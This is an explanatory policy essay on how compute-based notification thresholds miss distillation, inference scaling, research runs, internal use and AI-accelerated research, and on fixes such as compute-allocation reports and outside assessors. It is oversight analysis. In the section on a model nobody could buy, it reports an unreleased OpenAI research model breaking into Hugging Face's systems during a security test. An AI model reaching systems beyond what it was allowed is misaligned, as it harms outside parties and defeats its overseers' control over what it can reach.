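The split between pre-training and post-training at least shows where the developer is putting its effort. Synthetic data and distillation are harder to report. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and writes 5 trillion tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the writing takes

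2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP

A student with 100 billion parameters that trains once on those tokens needs

6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The student model's own training is well below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Adding the compute the teacher model used to write text for the student brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify. Neither count includes the teacher's own training, which gave the student much of its ability and might have taken hundreds of times as much compute as the student's training.

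Erben and colleagues suggest counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to changes in the released model's weights, with specific exclusions. They also offer guidelines for distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers. Such a rule makes notifications more comparable, but it is hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company. The student's developer may have bought the answers over the internet without knowing how many parameters the teacher has, and could then only roughly estimate the compute used to generate them.

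Ansari cites a study by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. Three of them build on existing models: fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing parts of others, and expanding one. An official could partly deal with these by requiring the developer to name every model it built on. The fourth is to use much more inference than usual, which needs no extra training.

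### Ability that comes from inference

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and selects the best. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference through inference. That is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic shows why the approach can be attractive. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If it makes 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 hard questions, and each attempt takes 2,000 tokens, the total is

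2 × 10^11 × 2,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 4 × 10^21 FLOP

which is only 0.4% of 10^24. A developer that wants to answer everyone's questions this way would need an enormous number of chips. One that wants to solve a few thousand research problems would not, and those problems might include the ones that worry a government most.

None of the three threshold regimes that Ansari compares, in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, addresses inference. Extending a reporting duty to inference would be difficult because it consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them from other software, whereas a large training run occupies a known customer's chips for months. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than a notice about one training run. An official could sensibly ask for less, such as the most compute a developer has used on a single task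 during testing. That would at least show whether the test results reflect what the model can do with a lot of compute.

### The research between notifications

Before a large training run, a developer tests ideas in many smaller ones. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to these smaller runs. Runs below the threshold don't require a notification, no matter how much compute they use in total.

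If OpenAI used half of its fleet, estimated earlier at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, for research and development throughout a year at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. A run like Example AI's would be under 4% of that. Experiments often run at lower utilisation, so the true total would probably be smaller, but even ten such notifications a year would probably account for less than half of the research compute. A developer could also use 10^27 FLOP on a hundred experiments of 10^25 each without filing an American-style notification, even if one of them produced the most important discovery of the year.

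Developers have good reasons not to report every experiment, and officials would have no use for thousands of notices about failed ideas. But officials also don't learn how much compute a company uses for experiments in total. If a company doubled that amount while its large runs stayed the same size, its notifications would show no change.

Continuous training would also make the record less clear. Erben and colleagues already find it hard to tell new models from modified ones because companies, OpenAI in particular, update them so often. Suppose Example AI kept 10,000 H100-equivalents training its model after release. At 40% utilisation, they would add about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP a week and take 42 weeks to add another 10^26. The company might release ten improved versions in that time. An official who scheduled tests for June would have examined only the first and would have no later date to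 plan around. In this case, it makes more sense to have developers report when they release a version, or when its test results improve by a set amount, than to wait for another 10^26 FLOP of training.

### A model that nobody could buy

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as an internal-only research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", one of the company's commercial models. The public learned of OpenAI's role when the company disclosed it on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate incident with another unreleased model.

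If the American rule of 2024 had been in force and the model's training had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, officials would have learned from a notification that OpenAI was training a second model of about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. The phrase "comparable in scale" suggests that the model passed this threshold only if GPT-5.6 Sol did. If officials had asked what the model was for, they could have learned that staff would use it without any public release, and perhaps offered to test it first.

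Officials could not have predicted the incident from the compute figure. The research model would have looked much like the commercial one by that measure, and the incident depended on how the research model behaved and what the company allowed it to reach during the test. Example AI's entry on security has the same limitation. Encryption and a short list of authorised employees protect the weights from theft, but they don't show whether a model under test can reach the internet.

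Existing laws do little to fill this gap. The EU's research exclusion may cover such models until they reach the market, and California's SB 53 asks large developers for summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. With almost no extra work, the notification could also ask whether employees or other AI systems will use the model before its release, and who will test it first. The developer would have to update the answers if they changed during training, but officials would no longer assume that the end of training and the start of use are months apart.

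### An acceleration that compute did not explain

Developers increasingly use unreleased models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research, capabilities will improve faster than the growth of training runs suggests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how far this has gone, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

The non-profit evaluator METR saw such evidence this year. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. They tentatively attributed about 80% of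 the current acceleration to help from AI.

If that is right, an official who followed Anthropic through its notifications could have had an accurate record of every large run and still missed one of the year's most important developments. The runs would have grown at about the usual rate, so the official would have expected about a year's worth of progress, but Anthropic made nearly two years' worth by METR's main measure.

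METR used data that a compute total does not include. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, test scores for internal models, studies of how much AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. The scores of unreleased models mattered a good deal. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump.

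The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so real research may have sped up by a different amount.

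Even if the figure were 1.4, progress would be faster than an official would predict from steady growth in compute. The official would have missed very little only if the figure were near 1.1, the bottom of the range. METR saw stronger evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the main conclusion.

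### Reporting what the chips are used for

Training notifications leave out experiments, inference and internal use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes an addition that would cover them, in which AI companies publish how they divide all their compute among different uses, perhaps every two weeks. The proposal is meant to check whether companies that have agreed to slow down have moved chips away from making models more capable. The figures would be just as useful to an official who only wanted to follow AI development.

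The company would first record every job and its chip-hours in a database, under one of four types: research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. For a research job, the company records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. If an AI agent started the job, the record identifies the agent. For inference, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It also keeps a transcript, unless the customer's contract bars it from retaining the customer's data.

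Next, the company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity was idle. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training better models, and using AI internally to help with either. It also includes work that improves both safety and capability, so a company cannot exclude a project by pointing to its safety benefits.

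In an invented example from Dean and Larsen, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to research that does not improve capabilities and 4% to detecting misuse. Another 2% serves customers but produces data that the company uses for training, and 7% is idle. Example AI's notification would cover only one job within the 64%. If the capabilities share rose to 75% while the largest run stayed the same size, a breakdown like this would show officials a change that the notifications had missed.

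An outside auditor would verify the figures, and the company would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, which might mislabel capabilities research or run it on chips missing from the database. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. That figure is a claim about a proposed system, not a result from a trial in a company.

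An error of 6% would be good enough to follow broad changes, but not to look for unreported runs. If it means 6% of all compute, then for a fleet like OpenAI's it comes to

0.06 × 1,743,000 ≈ 105,000 H100-equivalents

Example AI's entire run would fit within that, as would three simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. A government would still need notifications for individual runs, although an official who suspected a particular run could ask for the matching entries in the database.

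The cost of reporting is hard to estimate. Companies already keep many of the records to manage their clusters, so most of the extra work would be linking those records, classifying jobs and auditing the results. Five developers reporting every two weeks would produce 130 disclosures a year. The companies may care more about losing secrecy than about the money, because a rival that saw chips suddenly move from customers to research could guess that the company had found something promising. A confidential report to the government would avoid this, but outsiders couldn't check it.

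The scheme is much easier to run when there are few developers. An auditor could get to know five databases well, and because there are only a few large cloud providers, it could compare each developer's total with what its providers had supplied. That comparison would help catch research on rented chips that are missing from the database. It would work less well inside Google and Meta, where the auditor would have to decide which parts of the company count as the AI developer.

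At least one large developer, Anthropic, accepts the general idea. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute, AI's share of the research, and how well people oversee the companies' AI agents, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety during METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. A company may be willing to publish such figures before it is ready to let anyone verify them.

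### Reporting how much of the research AI does

A second addition would cover progress that comes from better research rather than more compute. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed disclosure of AI's part in building new models. DiMolfetta reports that the proposal would give Washington a closer look at that role while a task force under Jay Clayton works out the government's relationship with developers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports more disclosure of this kind on the grounds that automated research could speed up AI progress with little warning, while most of the best information stays inside companies.

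It is hard to decide what companies should measure. They could easily ask their engineers how much faster AI makes them, but people are poor judges of this. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure but can be misleading, since a company could automate nearly all its programming and still be held up by a lack of chips or good ideas.

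Even a well-informed company can choose how to describe a result. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller acceleration. An official should therefore ask for the estimate, its range and the data behind it, as well as whether the company has crossed a threshold.

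Collecting this from a handful of developers would take few staff. Comparing the answers would be harder, because each company has its own tools, internal tests and ways of dividing up the work. Common measurements would help, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for them in September, along with shared procedures for reporting incidents. With so few companies, a government could settle the definitions with their engineers in a series of meetings. But the companies would then have a strong say in what the government counts, and they may prefer measures that make them look cautious.

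### Sending in outsiders

Outside assessors can examine capabilities directly, including those of models that a company keeps for itself. They can also combine evidence in ways a standard form doesn't allow, for instance by asking staff why a score rose when compute did not. If the government also requires notifications, it will know which models to send assessors to examine and roughly when those models will be ready.

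Bot Mutiny estimates that METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. That is 27.5 person-weeks, or 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week, over three times the 330 hours that American officials expected each company to spend on a year of reporting. Paying for that work would still cost very little compared with a $576 million training run. Two assessments a year at each of five developers would take about 275 person-weeks, or roughly six people working full time. The 27.5 person-weeks don't include the time Anthropic's own staff spent gathering data and answering questions.

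A small number of developers makes such visits feasible. METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which covers four of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, all but SpaceXAI. Keeping the assessors independent is harder. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. Losing access to one developer matters more when there are only five to assess.

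A government could reduce that dependence by requiring companies by law to give it access. It could also see information that a company would not publish, and keep it secret. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reason to withhold it from competitors but not from officials bound to secrecy. The European Commission can already demand information and access to models from companies under its jurisdiction. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment.

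How often assessors visit also matters when progress is this fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, which is about as long as Example AI would need to train its next model.
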